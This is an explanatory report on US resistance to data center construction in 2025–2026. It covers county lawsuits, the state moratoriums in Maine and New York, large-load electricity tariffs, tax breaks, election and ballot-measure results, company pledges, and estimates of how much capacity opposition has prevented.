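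The litigation lasted about two and a half years. A mistake over a newspaper notice invalidated the approval, but the election probably did as much to end the project, because the developers could no longer rely on the board to approve it again.

Opponents in Virginia are unlikely to win another case on exactly the same grounds. State lawmakers removed the six-day rule in 2025, and the county had already updated its ordinance. The notices of December 2 and 5 would probably have met the new state timing rule, but the county would still have broken the separate rule about making the documents available.

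The Digital Gateway also shows how much one counting decision can change a tracker's total. QTS withdrew in the third quarter of 2026. Valued at $24.7 billion, the project would make up 39% of Relae's $64 billion total for that quarter. Valued at $100 billion, it would exceed Relae's total and make up about three-quarters of Heatmap Pro's $130 billion. The gap between the two totals could exist because Heatmap Pro used the higher value, while Relae used the lower one or counted the project in an earlier quarter.

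### When delay is enough

If a lawsuit postpones both the spending and the income by a year, a data center that was worth building is usually still worth building. The danger for the developer is that something it needs will expire during the delay.

A delay can outlast the developer's option to buy the land. If the option lasts 18 months and the rezoning takes two years, the developer has to negotiate an extension, buy land it may never be able to use, or give up the site. The landowner may ask for more money or decide not to sell.

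A developer that loses the land can also lose its place in line for electricity. Utilities often require large customers to pay deposits, meet deadlines and prove that they control a site. If a developer can't satisfy these requirements, the utility may offer the capacity to someone else, and a new application could take years.

A delay can also cause a developer to lose its tenant, because a company that needs computers running by a certain date may negotiate the right to cancel its lease if the building is late. At an assumed rent of $120 per kilowatt per month, a 100 MW data center would earn $144 million a year, possibly from a single tenant. Lenders expect that rent to repay their loans, so a developer that loses its tenant may also lose its financing.

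These contracts are usually private, which makes it hard to prove that an expired deadline ended a particular project. The closest documented case is Natelli Investments' 250 MW project, which the developer withdrew, blaming delays from zoning changes. Fortune reported that the campus was planned for about 190 acres in Wake County, North Carolina. It isn't clear whether Natelli lost its land, power or tenant because of the delay.

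A lawsuit may not delay some projects, because their developers have to wait for power anyway. Juriga and Ray cite a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a data center on undeveloped land takes two to three years to build, while grid studies and upgrades usually take four to eight. If power is six years away and construction takes three, a developer could spend almost three years in court and still open on time, as long as it kept its land, its tenant and its place in line for power.

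Delay is therefore most dangerous to a developer with a short land option, little money and a tenant that needs the data center soon. Residents rarely know the terms of the developer's agreements with the landowner and tenant, so they may not know whether they need to delay a project for three months or three years.

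## How have governments and companies responded?

A county can reject a data center within its borders, but it doesn't set electricity rates or state sales taxes and can't block projects in neighboring counties. Opponents have therefore also appealed to state governments, where lawmakers filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026. By May 15, at least 39 states had such bills and ten had enacted some, according to LexisNexis' *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States*.

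The bills also became less likely to offer incentives to data centers. Bernard (2026), who tracked legislation for an environmental justice group, reports in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that about 98 of 308 bills in an earlier set created or increased such incentives. In the 2026 legislatures, about 54 of 473 did, and some of those rewarded developers for reducing harm, for example by using nuclear power.

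Statewide moratoriums attracted the most attention, but few bills advanced far. In March, the legislative tracking firm MultiState counted 14 moratorium bills in 11 states, proposing pauses of three months to four years. None had passed its first chamber. The number of states with such bills later reached 15, according to a memo for the North Dakota Legislature (2026), and the legislatures of Maine and New York passed moratoriums.

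### How Maine's ban failed

Maine's bill, L.D. 307, would have stopped the state and its towns from permitting any data center of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. In the meantime, a 13-member council would have studied where data centers should go. The House passed the bill 79–62 and the Senate 21–13.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium bill on April 24, 2026, because of a proposed $550 million data center at a former paper mill in Jay that closed in 2023. Based on the cost per megawatt of other projects, the data center's capacity would be about 40 to 55 MW, well above the bill's threshold. In her veto message, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay (Maine governor's office, 2026). She expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. That is an investment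 of about $5.5 million per permanent job, compared with almost $9 million for a typical data center in Virginia.

The House then voted 72–65 in favor of overriding the veto, 20 votes short of the required two-thirds, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*. The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, said the failed override left regulation to individual communities. In November, Maine voters approved three local moratoriums and a partial ban.

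### What New York halted

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026, pausing discretionary state environmental permits for new or expanded data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including quantum computing and biomedical research, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

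A project can also continue if the Department of Environmental Conservation declared its application complete before July 14. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that starting construction isn't enough to exempt a project from the pause.

Towns can still approve data centers, and projects that need no discretionary state permit can go ahead. But backup generators often need a state air permit, so local approval probably won't be enough for most projects of 50 MW or more.

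The order has no fixed end date, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide environmental review. Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but the pause could last longer if the review runs late. News reports call the pause a one-year moratorium, and Quartz (2026) wrote that it would last no more than a year.

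The review must include a public hearing and cover energy, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. The order also gave state officials 60 days to write a guide for towns negotiating benefits with developers and to form a working group on grid connections. The department must consider making data centers pay upfront for grid upgrades and contribute to an insurance pool that would protect other customers if a data center closed early. Nearly 12 GW of data center requests were waiting for grid connections in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had joined the queue in 2025.

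New York's legislature sought more restrictions, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4 by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to ION Analytics. The act would pause permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for a year, create separate electricity and water rates for them, and impose labor and renewable energy requirements on facilities as small as 5 MW. Governor Hochul's office called the bill complicated. In September, she announced more reporting requirements for developers and operators (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*). She had not signed the act by December 2, when its supporters held a rally covered in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

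If Hochul and the legislature agree on a 20 MW threshold, the unsigned bill could still apply to data centers that developers plan at just under 50 MW in response to the order.

### Where the other states stand

AI advocates feared that New York would encourage Democrats elsewhere to follow its lead, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). Three weeks later, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to do so, even though in most states at least one city or county had moved to pause construction.

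Texas came closest to New York's order, which paused environmental permits for data centers. Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centers, pending an audit of the projects. That could stop more capacity than New York's order because developers have planned far more data centers in Texas.

The table shows the main outcomes, drawn from ION Analytics, McGuireWoods' *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry*, CPE's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* and the sources above.

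| State | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York | Governor paused state environmental permits; broader bill unsigned on December 2 |
| Texas | Governor halted new grid connections pending an audit |
| Maine | Governor vetoed a moratorium; override failed |
| Vermont | Governor vetoed a data center bill, HB 727; override failed |
| Georgia, New Hampshire, Oklahoma | Moratorium bills failed |
| Michigan, North Carolina, South Carolina | Moratorium bills still in committee in early summer |
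| South Dakota | Moratorium bills failed; a new law lets local governments ban or regulate data centers |
| Oregon | One-year pause on a standard property tax break for new data centers |
| New Jersey | New law creates a separate process for setting data centers' electricity rates |
| Pennsylvania | New law that its governor called the "strictest guardrails in the nation" |

States have been much more willing to change the terms for data centers than to stop them. Most legislatures finished their regular sessions by the summer, so the next large batch of bills will come in 2027, from lawmakers elected after the backlash became national news.

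### How a large-load tariff works

A utility that builds a substation and lines for a data center recovers the cost over decades. If the data center opens at half its planned size, or never opens, other customers can end up paying the unrecovered cost. A large-load tariff, which sets special prices and contract terms for very large users, moves that risk to the data center.

Ohio regulators approved a data center tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. A new data center larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years for the data center to build up to full size. The owner must also prove that it can afford the contract and pay an exit fee if it cancels.

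Suppose a data center signs up for 100 MW and the utility charges an illustrative $10 per kilowatt per month for its wires. If the data center uses only 40 MW, an ordinary tariff based on use would bring in $400,000 a month. A tariff that bills for at least 85% of the 100 MW would bring in $850,000. An exit fee of three years' minimum payments would be about $31 million.

These terms also help show which projects are serious. After the tariff took effect and developers had to commit money, data center requests for service from AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some developers had probably reserved power at several sites while planning to build at only one. The drop gives residents and journalists reason to be cautious about announced capacity.

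The Ohio tariff protects other customers from paying for unused wires, but it does little about the wholesale cost of power, which caused most of the recent increase in bills in PJM's region. Dominion Energy's new rate class in Virginia goes further by also covering generation. From January 2027, customers of 25 MW or more will sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their generation capacity. A shortage of power plants can still raise the market price for everyone under these terms.

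New Jersey's law is part of a package of three that Governor Mikie Sherrill signed in July 2026. The other two removed a bonus on utilities' profits for belonging to the regional grid and required state approval for more kinds of transmission projects, according to an advocacy release, readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026).

### Repealing tax breaks

Lawmakers have found it easier to trim tax breaks than to repeal them. Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity in 2025, but the same law extended the exemption for their equipment to 35 years. The equipment exemption is probably worth more to an AI data center because its computers are expensive. Oregon's one-year pause affects only standard property tax breaks in enterprise zones, where local governments use tax relief to attract business. Hochul has said she will seek to repeal New York's sales tax exemption for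 large data centers, which would require the legislature's approval.

In 2024, Georgia Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a bipartisan bill to suspend the state's exemption, according to *Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard and Democrats pounce*, an opinion column in The Blaze.

Some states were still considering new tax exemptions for data centers in early 2026. *VT Data Center Overview* (McWard, 2026), a presentation to Vermont lawmakers, lists proposals for a full sales tax exemption in Colorado and a 50-year exemption in South Dakota. A committee rejected the South Dakota bill on February 4. A state that repeals its exemption alone risks losing projects to a neighbor that keeps one, so each legislature has a reason to wait for the others.

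### The 2025 elections

Data centers first became a prominent issue in statewide races in November 2025. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after promising to make data centers pay their fair share of energy costs. John McAuliff, another Democrat, made data centers central to his campaign and won a Republican-held seat in the House of Delegates. Mikie Sherrill won in New Jersey after promising to freeze electricity rates.

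Georgia provided the most direct test because voters there elect the commissioners who regulate utilities. Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard won Republican-held seats on the Public Service Commission, each with more than 60% of the vote. Hubbard told Wired that affordability was the top issue and data centers were "a very close second". Before the two took office, the commission approved about 10 GW of new power for Georgia Power, mostly to serve data centers.

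Democrats also did well that day in races where data centers hardly came up. There were no exit polls on whether people voted with data centers in mind (Fortune, 2025), and high electricity bills would have hurt the party in power whatever their cause.

### Did data centers decide races in 2026?

In local primaries in 2026, voters in Stokes County, North Carolina, removed two commissioners who had approved a zoning request for a large data center days earlier, Heatmap reported. In Oldham County, Kentucky, two magistrates who had voted against a moratorium faced primary challengers. One lost and the other narrowly won, while the magistrate who had led the push for the moratorium took 82% of the vote, according to WVXU's *The fight over data centers was front and center in local Kentucky* (2026).

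In southeastern Wyoming, several candidates who wanted a moratorium failed to advance in August. News From The States (2026) reported that none of the leading city council candidates or Republican nominees for county commissioner clearly opposed data centers.

By then, candidates of both parties were running advertisements against data centers (Brookings, *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans, including those of Texas, Georgia and Ohio. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) attributes the results partly to data centers, along with high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) links data centers to a surprise Democratic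 win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

The best available estimate of data centers' effect on voting comes from Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, which compared 1,540 counties in 16 states. Counties with large data centers shifted 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same states, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). The pattern appeared in 14 of the 16 states, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But data centers are built in places with land, power and fiber-optic cables, and those places may have shifted for other reasons. The group warned that it had found an association and had not shown that data centers caused the shift.

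The difference was smaller in a more careful comparison that accounted for past voting, population, race and whether the county was rural. Among counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points, those with a proposed data center shifted 1.1 points more than those without.

The group also found that the Republican vote in strongly Republican host counties fell by an extra 1.1%, with no significant change in the Democratic vote. That suggests some Republicans stayed home. But in a county that normally splits 65–35, that drop would narrow the margin by only about half a point, so it can't explain all of the 2.1-point gap the group found in those counties.

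Each of these effects is small compared with the national swing. Rural counties moved more than 15 points toward Democrats from 2024, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Rural Voters in GOP Strongholds Helped Carry Democrats* (2026). The Daily Yonder found that most data centers in progress are in metropolitan areas, although the large ones are outsized investments in the rural places that get them. Most rural counties therefore can't have swung because of a data center of their own. If host counties cast 30% of a state's votes and data centers caused all of the 2.2 points, the statewide effect would be about 0.7 points. That could decide a close race, but not most of the races Democrats won.

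### The ballot measures

Local ballot measures are better evidence because they asked voters about data centers directly. On November 3, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

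The 27 included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, will now hold a vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, will require financial guarantees from large data centers that seek certain tax incentives. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Voters had also favored limits in all six contests held earlier in the year. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, had three more measures scheduled for December.

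The results are lopsided, but the places were not a random sample. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, and measures often reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. The electorates were also small. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) counted 265,967 votes in 47 contests, about 5,700 per contest, in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, written for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. They found that 77% of the votes were for restrictions. They called all 47 measures moratoriums, although most were not. Still, 77% is close to the share opposed among people who took a side in the national polls, so these towns may not be very unusual.

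### What Washington has done

President Donald Trump has tried to keep data centers from raising electricity bills without limiting their construction. On January 12, 2026, he posted, "I never want Americans to pay higher Electricity bills because of Data Centers." That week, the White House and a group of governors urged PJM to hold an emergency auction in which technology companies would sign 15-year contracts to pay for new power plants. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to supply or buy the new power their data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades. The pledge is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it.

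Trump kept defending data centers as other politicians backed away. In August, he said that if he were a mayor or governor, "I would absolutely want it," because of the jobs and taxes (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*). In October, he urged companies to pay a "dividend" to communities or their residents.

The Trump administration is enthusiastic about data centers but has been fairly cautious about overriding local governments. A July 2025 executive order sped up federal permits for large data centers and offered them federal land, but most projects are on private land and depend on local permits. In October 2025, the Energy Department asked federal regulators to take a larger role in connecting users of more than 20 MW to transmission lines. That could weaken states' control over grid connections, but it wouldn't override local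 zoning.

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws called for a federal law that would override many state rules on AI. The proposal was to leave alone state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms, and so would not override county zoning codes.

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data center construction in December 2025. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt new AI data centers until Congress adopts protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Democrats' victory in November makes a hearing on the bill more likely. But it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law before 2029, and Democratic governors' hesitation over state moratoriums suggests that the party isn't united on the issue.

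### Microsoft's five promises

Microsoft announced its Community-First AI Infrastructure plan on January 13, 2026, the day after Trump's post, which had promised changes from the company. It has five parts:

| Promise | How Microsoft says it will do it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Its data centers won't raise others' electricity prices | Ask utilities and regulators for rates that cover the full cost of serving it | Its demand can still raise wholesale prices |
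| It will replace more water than it uses | Cut water use per unit of computing capacity by 40% by 2030 and fund local water projects | Total use can grow, and replacing water over a year doesn't reduce demand on the hottest day |
| It will create local jobs | Train construction workers with unions and data center staff with colleges | Permanent jobs remain few |
| It will add to the local tax base | Not ask for reductions in local property taxes | State sales tax exemptions are a separate benefit |
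| It will invest in the community | Fund AI training and local nonprofits | The amount is at Microsoft's discretion |

The tax promise is the easiest to check, since a county would know at once if Microsoft asked for an abatement. It also requires Microsoft to give up something valuable. The electricity promise matters more to most residents, but Microsoft can't keep it on its own, because regulators set the rates and the market sets the price of power.

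OpenAI followed in January with a promise to pay its own way on energy at the sites of Stargate, its data center program. In February, Anthropic promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, and to cover the price increases that the data centers would otherwise cause for consumers. Covering price increases goes further than paying for grid upgrades, but it requires estimating how much the data centers raise prices, and the disagreements over PJM's prices show how hard that is.

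### Do pledges change votes?

There is little evidence that companies' pledges reduce local opposition. Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, approved 15 more Microsoft data centers in late January, but Microsoft was already building there and had local support. In San Marcos, Texas, a proposal lost 5–2 in February even though its developer had made stronger promises about water. Opposition to a local data center rose by 12 points between Annenberg's spring and summer polls, after companies had made most of the big pledges, though it might have risen more without them.

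Cash may not work much better. In October, Heatmap Pro asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time payment they would accept for a data center near them. A majority said no amount would be enough, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Among those who named a price, the median was around $10,000, but the average was $146,000 because some entered the maximum of $999,999.

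The University of Virginia's survey suggested that a $10,000 rebate could raise support to nearly 60%. Heatmap Pro asked about a data center nearby and included "no amount" as an answer, which makes refusing easier. Responses to real offers have been closer to Heatmap Pro's result. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint proposed paying residents $10,000 each, and residents compared the offer to a bribe. An offer made during a dispute can look like an admission that the project will do harm.

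A proper test would compare similar projects with and without binding commitments, such as a noise limit with fines or a contract that guarantees tax revenue. Company-wide pledges are a poor substitute for these commitments because the board voting on a rezoning can't enforce them.

### Lawsuits, lobbying and advertising

Developers have had more success with lawsuits, at least against small governments. In September 2025, four of the five board members in Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a $7 billion project for OpenAI and Oracle (Lord, 2026, *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach*). The developer, Related Digital, sued within days, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate land use. Michigan law restricts such exclusions when there is a demonstrated need for the use.

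The township settled in October and let the project go ahead. In return, it got limits on the site and about $14 million, or 0.2% of the project's original price, for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes. The case shows that a lawsuit can frighten a small township into settling, but no court decided whether the refusal had been legal. A large county with its own lawyers could afford to wait for a ruling.

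Lobbying has been less effective. In October 2025, former senator Kyrsten Sinema spoke in favor of a proposed AI data center in Chandler, Arizona, and warned city officials that federal law would soon remove their power to decide. The City Council unanimously rejected the project that December, the same day Trump signed the order leaving data center infrastructure out of his plan.

Industry lobbyists have done better in statehouses. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told CPE that states with moratoriums could lose investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue. Most moratorium bills failed, but not necessarily because of lobbying. Lawmakers had their own reasons to want the money, and in Maine the decisive pressure came from a town that wanted its data center.

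Meta spent about $6.4 million in late 2025 on advertising, including its Altoona commercial, aimed partly at state capitals. Public opinion turned sharply against data centers during the following year. It might have shifted further without the ads, but rising electricity bills and hundreds of local campaigns counteracted their effect.

### Who should decide?

Governor Mills argued for local choice when she vetoed Maine's ban. "We must consider the perspective of the Town of Jay," she wrote, and the town wanted the project. The same principle would let another town refuse a data center. Local officials know the site, and their voters will live with the noise and traffic. The strongest objection to local choice is that a data center can raise electricity bills for households far beyond the county that had no vote on it, while the county keeps the tax revenue.

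Supporters of state standards want rules that cover those wider costs and spare each town from negotiating alone with a trillion-dollar company. Hochul promised "the strongest standards in the nation for data center development", according to Fortune (2026). A state can set electricity rates, require disclosure of water use and stop towns from bidding against each other with tax breaks. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West argue for holding companies accountable instead of relying on pauses. But a state's authority also ends at its border, and if strict rules push a project into a neighboring state on the same grid, the first state loses the tax revenue and its residents may still pay higher wholesale prices.

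The argument for federal override is that AI is a national priority and thousands of local boards shouldn't be able to obstruct it. In his December 2025 order, Trump made the broader argument that "United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." Congress could limit local obstruction of data centers without abolishing local zoning, as it did for cell towers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Under that law, towns can regulate cell towers, but they must decide within a reasonable time and support a refusal with substantial evidence, and they can't effectively prohibit service.

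A similar law for data centers would have a weaker justification. A phone network needs towers near its customers, and an interstate pipeline needs an unbroken route, so one local refusal can leave a gap that building elsewhere can't fill. A data center used to train AI models can go almost anywhere with enough land, power and fiber-optic cable. Overriding one county mostly decides which neighbors have to live beside the building, unless so many places refuse that the country runs short of suitable sites.

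## Has opposition slowed the AI build-out?

US developers have not run short of sites yet. In the first half of 2026, the real estate firm CBRE counted a record 7,481 MW of data centers under construction in its eight primary markets, 24.8% more than a year earlier, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). Finished capacity in those markets, which include Northern Virginia, Atlanta and Phoenix, grew 33.7% to 10,903 MW. Only 1.4% of it was vacant, and tenants had leased 80.4% of the capacity under construction.

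Many of the largest AI campuses are outside CBRE's eight markets. Davis and Olson reported in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026) that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add more than 50 GW in 2027, with nearly half of that already at an advanced stage of construction. That figure may be worldwide, since 50 GW is about 60% of what 451 Research expected all American data centers to need in 2026.

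The industry could grow at a record pace and still grow more slowly than it would have without opposition. Measuring any slowdown would require comparing what companies built with what they would have built if nobody had objected, which can't be observed directly.

### Spending kept rising

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, as Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They raised their planned spending for the year from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion by October, even as cancellations climbed. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

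One of the four, Microsoft, lowered its spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, a cut of less than 3%, because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. It's unclear whether local opposition contributed to those delays.

In May, *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the value of blocked projects at 8% to 20% of one year's capital spending by the six largest companies. The rating agency Moody's expected that spending to reach $785 billion in 2026. With Heatmap's later total of $260 billion for blocked projects, the ratio would be about 33%. This ratio doesn't measure the share of spending that opponents stopped, because a cancelled campus might have taken ten years to build and the companies' budgets cover the whole world. The budgets also go largely to computers, which a company can install somewhere else. In the third quarter,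 Google spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centers.

### A pipeline of 331 GW

The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 331 GW of planned data centers in the United States after the first quarter of 2026, with 43% under active development (Connelly, 2026, *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines*). Developers added 36 GW that quarter. The American Public Power Association reported that they had added more than 60 GW in the third quarter of 2025.

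Opposition may have contributed to this slowdown, along with the grid limits and regulatory complexity that Connelly mentions. But early figures for a quarter can be too low. In March, *‘A bend in the trajectory’* (Munis, 2026) reported that developers had added only 25 GW in the last quarter of 2025. Connelly describes the 36 GW as a 19% fall from that quarter, which implies that developers had added about 44 GW. Wood Mackenzie had probably found more projects by then.

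LandGate, a company that sells data on sites, found that announcements were still accelerating, with 819 new projects from January to October 2026 compared with 764 in all of 2025 (Hispa, 2026, *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report*). Both trends can be real if developers are announcing more but smaller projects.

The cancelled projects can't all be counted as lost capacity, because developers were never going to build most of the pipeline. Heatmap's $260 billion in cancelled projects corresponds to about 22 GW, or 7% of the 331 GW pipeline, at $12 million per megawatt, the rate Relae uses to estimate missing prices.

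### One tenant, many proposals

Announcing a data center costs little. A developer can take an option on a farm, ask a utility for power and issue a press release before it has a tenant, a loan or any equipment on order. A site may suddenly become very valuable if a large tenant appears, so it makes sense for a developer to have several sites ready and abandon most of them.

Totals of cancelled capacity can overstate how much opposition has slowed the build-out, because several proposals may compete to meet the same demand. Suppose a hyperscaler wants one 300 MW data center, and three developers competing for the contract each apply for power and zoning at two sites. The six proposals total 1,800 MW. If residents defeat five of them, a tracker could correctly record 1,500 MW of cancelled capacity, even though the hyperscaler would still get its data center at the sixth site.

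*Powering AI*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, forecasts that data centers will need roughly 120 GW of new power by 2030. It finds that utilities' pending requests from large customers total about nine times that amount, and that the contracted and high-confidence projects alone total twice the forecast.

Texas has the most extreme example of speculative requests for power. By April 2026, customers had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to connect more than 410 GW of new demand, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Data centers accounted for more than 87% of the requests by capacity. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis report (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), classifies 311 GW as "phantom" demand. Speculative requests began to slow after a new state law made applicants prove that they controlled a site and pay at least $100,000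 for a study. That fee is tiny compared with the cost of a data center, so the developers it deterred can't have been very committed.

Peter Freed, Meta's director of energy strategy from 2014 to 2024, thinks "maybe 10%" of proposed projects will become fully built campuses. In a February 2026 conversation released by Heatmap News, he said inexperienced developers' projects were failing because of permits, community opposition, long waits for power and difficulty raising so much money.

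Freed's 10% is an expert's guess at the share of projects that will meet a high standard. A campus that opens three of its ten planned buildings would not meet it but would still add a lot of computing power. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein consider about 35% of planned facilities feasible.

These two figures allow a rough estimate of how much capacity opponents prevented. If 10% to 35% of the 22 GW would otherwise have opened, the cancellations in the first nine months of 2026 eliminated about 2 to 8 GW of future capacity. 451 Research expects power demand from American data centers to grow by about 85 GW between 2026 and 2030, so the loss would be 3% to 9% of that growth.

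The true figure could be higher, because a developer who reaches a public hearing is probably more serious than average. It could also be lower, because some developers build elsewhere after a refusal.

### What happens after a refusal

Tract is the best-known example of a developer moving a project to another site. Three months after giving up its first Arizona site in May 2024, it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, according to Data Center Watch. If Tract builds the second campus, residents near the first site will have moved the project and delayed it slightly. But the second project could fail too.

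In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer, Related Digital, kept its original site. The township board had rejected the project, but the township settled the developer's lawsuit and construction began. Data Center Frontier reported that Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone have since secured $16 billion in construction financing for the campus, which Oracle will lease.

Daniel Aldrich, a professor at Northeastern University, argues in the university's *Economist Snapshot* that "developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate." He compares data centers to other controversial facilities, which have usually been built somewhere eventually. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, experienced companies hold land in several places at once. If a vote looks likely to go against them, they withdraw to avoid a formal refusal that opponents elsewhere could cite.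 They then go to a friendlier county, submit a smaller design or choose an old industrial site that needs fewer approvals.

Some developers don't succeed in relocating their projects. Provident withdrew from two neighboring towns in Indiana, and Diode Ventures gave up its Texas site two years after losing the one in Peculiar, Missouri. Relocating may get harder as opposition spreads. When Tract left its first site in 2024, developers could still find many places where nobody had heard of a fight over a data center. By March 2026, Data Center Watch had found opposition groups in 49 states.

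No published study seems to have tracked a large set of refused data centers to see how many moved elsewhere, how much later and at what cost. Aldrich's argument therefore depends on experience with other facilities and on a few cases. Reporters are also more likely to notice a developer that tries again elsewhere than one that quietly gives up.

The market figures are consistent with developers relocating projects in response to opposition. Atlanta had 2,882 MW under construction in the first half of 2026 and overtook Northern Virginia, which had 2,420 MW. CBRE attributes Northern Virginia's slower growth partly to limits on land, permits and power. It also reports gigawatt-scale plans in rural Georgia, where officials are less likely to refuse permission. But Georgia also offers tax incentives and has available transmission lines, so developers might have gone there anyway.

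### How many projects are late, and why?

In February 2026, the energy research firm Sightline Climate forecast that 30% to 50% of the large data centers due to open that year would slip to 2027 or later. In 2025, 26% of projects had been late. Developers had planned 140 projects for 2026, totaling 16 GW, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). Sightline blamed power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment for the delays. Developers of a quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed how they would get electricity (Latitude Media, 2026).

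Sightline found that only 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction. Since a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, hardly any of the other 11 GW could have opened by December if work really hadn't started. About 70% of the capacity would then have been late, well above Sightline's own range, so the firm must have expected some of these projects to be further along than they looked.

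In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) gave the same forecast as in February and attributed it to a firm called Currence: 16 GW due in 2026, of which 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW showed no visible progress. A new count five months later would surely have produced different figures, so these are probably the February numbers republished.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline's count is badly wrong. Using satellite images to track construction, they found that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They also argue that many of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress.

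SemiAnalysis's forecast of what North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. Its forecast for data centers that other companies build and lease out changed by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them, but it uses satellite images, which are much better evidence of construction than press releases.

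This stability shows that opposition had little effect on capacity due in 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about later years. A data center that opens in 2026 usually got its local approval in 2024 or 2025, before most of the moratoriums and refusals. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later, so the lost sites would start to affect capacity then.

### Other things that stop data centers

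Developers need several things to build a data center, including local approval, and they have found ways around most of the shortages. The table draws on Knuhtsen and colleagues, Freed, Lichtenberg and Fitzgerald.

| Constraint | How bad it is | What developers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Waits of 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas | Generate power on site, or pay for a dedicated power plant |
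| Transformers and other electrical equipment | Some major manufacturers have sold out three to four years ahead | Pay deposits early, or buy from Chinese suppliers |
| Gas turbines | Waits of several years | Use smaller engines or fuel cells |
| Skilled labor | Electricians are scarce in many markets | Bring in workers, or use factory-built sections |
| Memory chips | Moody's expected prices to rise by more than 50% in one quarter | Sign long-term purchase agreements |
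| Finance | The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow fell 70% in a year | Borrow, or lease from developers that borrow |
| Local approval | Refusals and moratoriums are rising | Move, redesign, sue or offer benefits |

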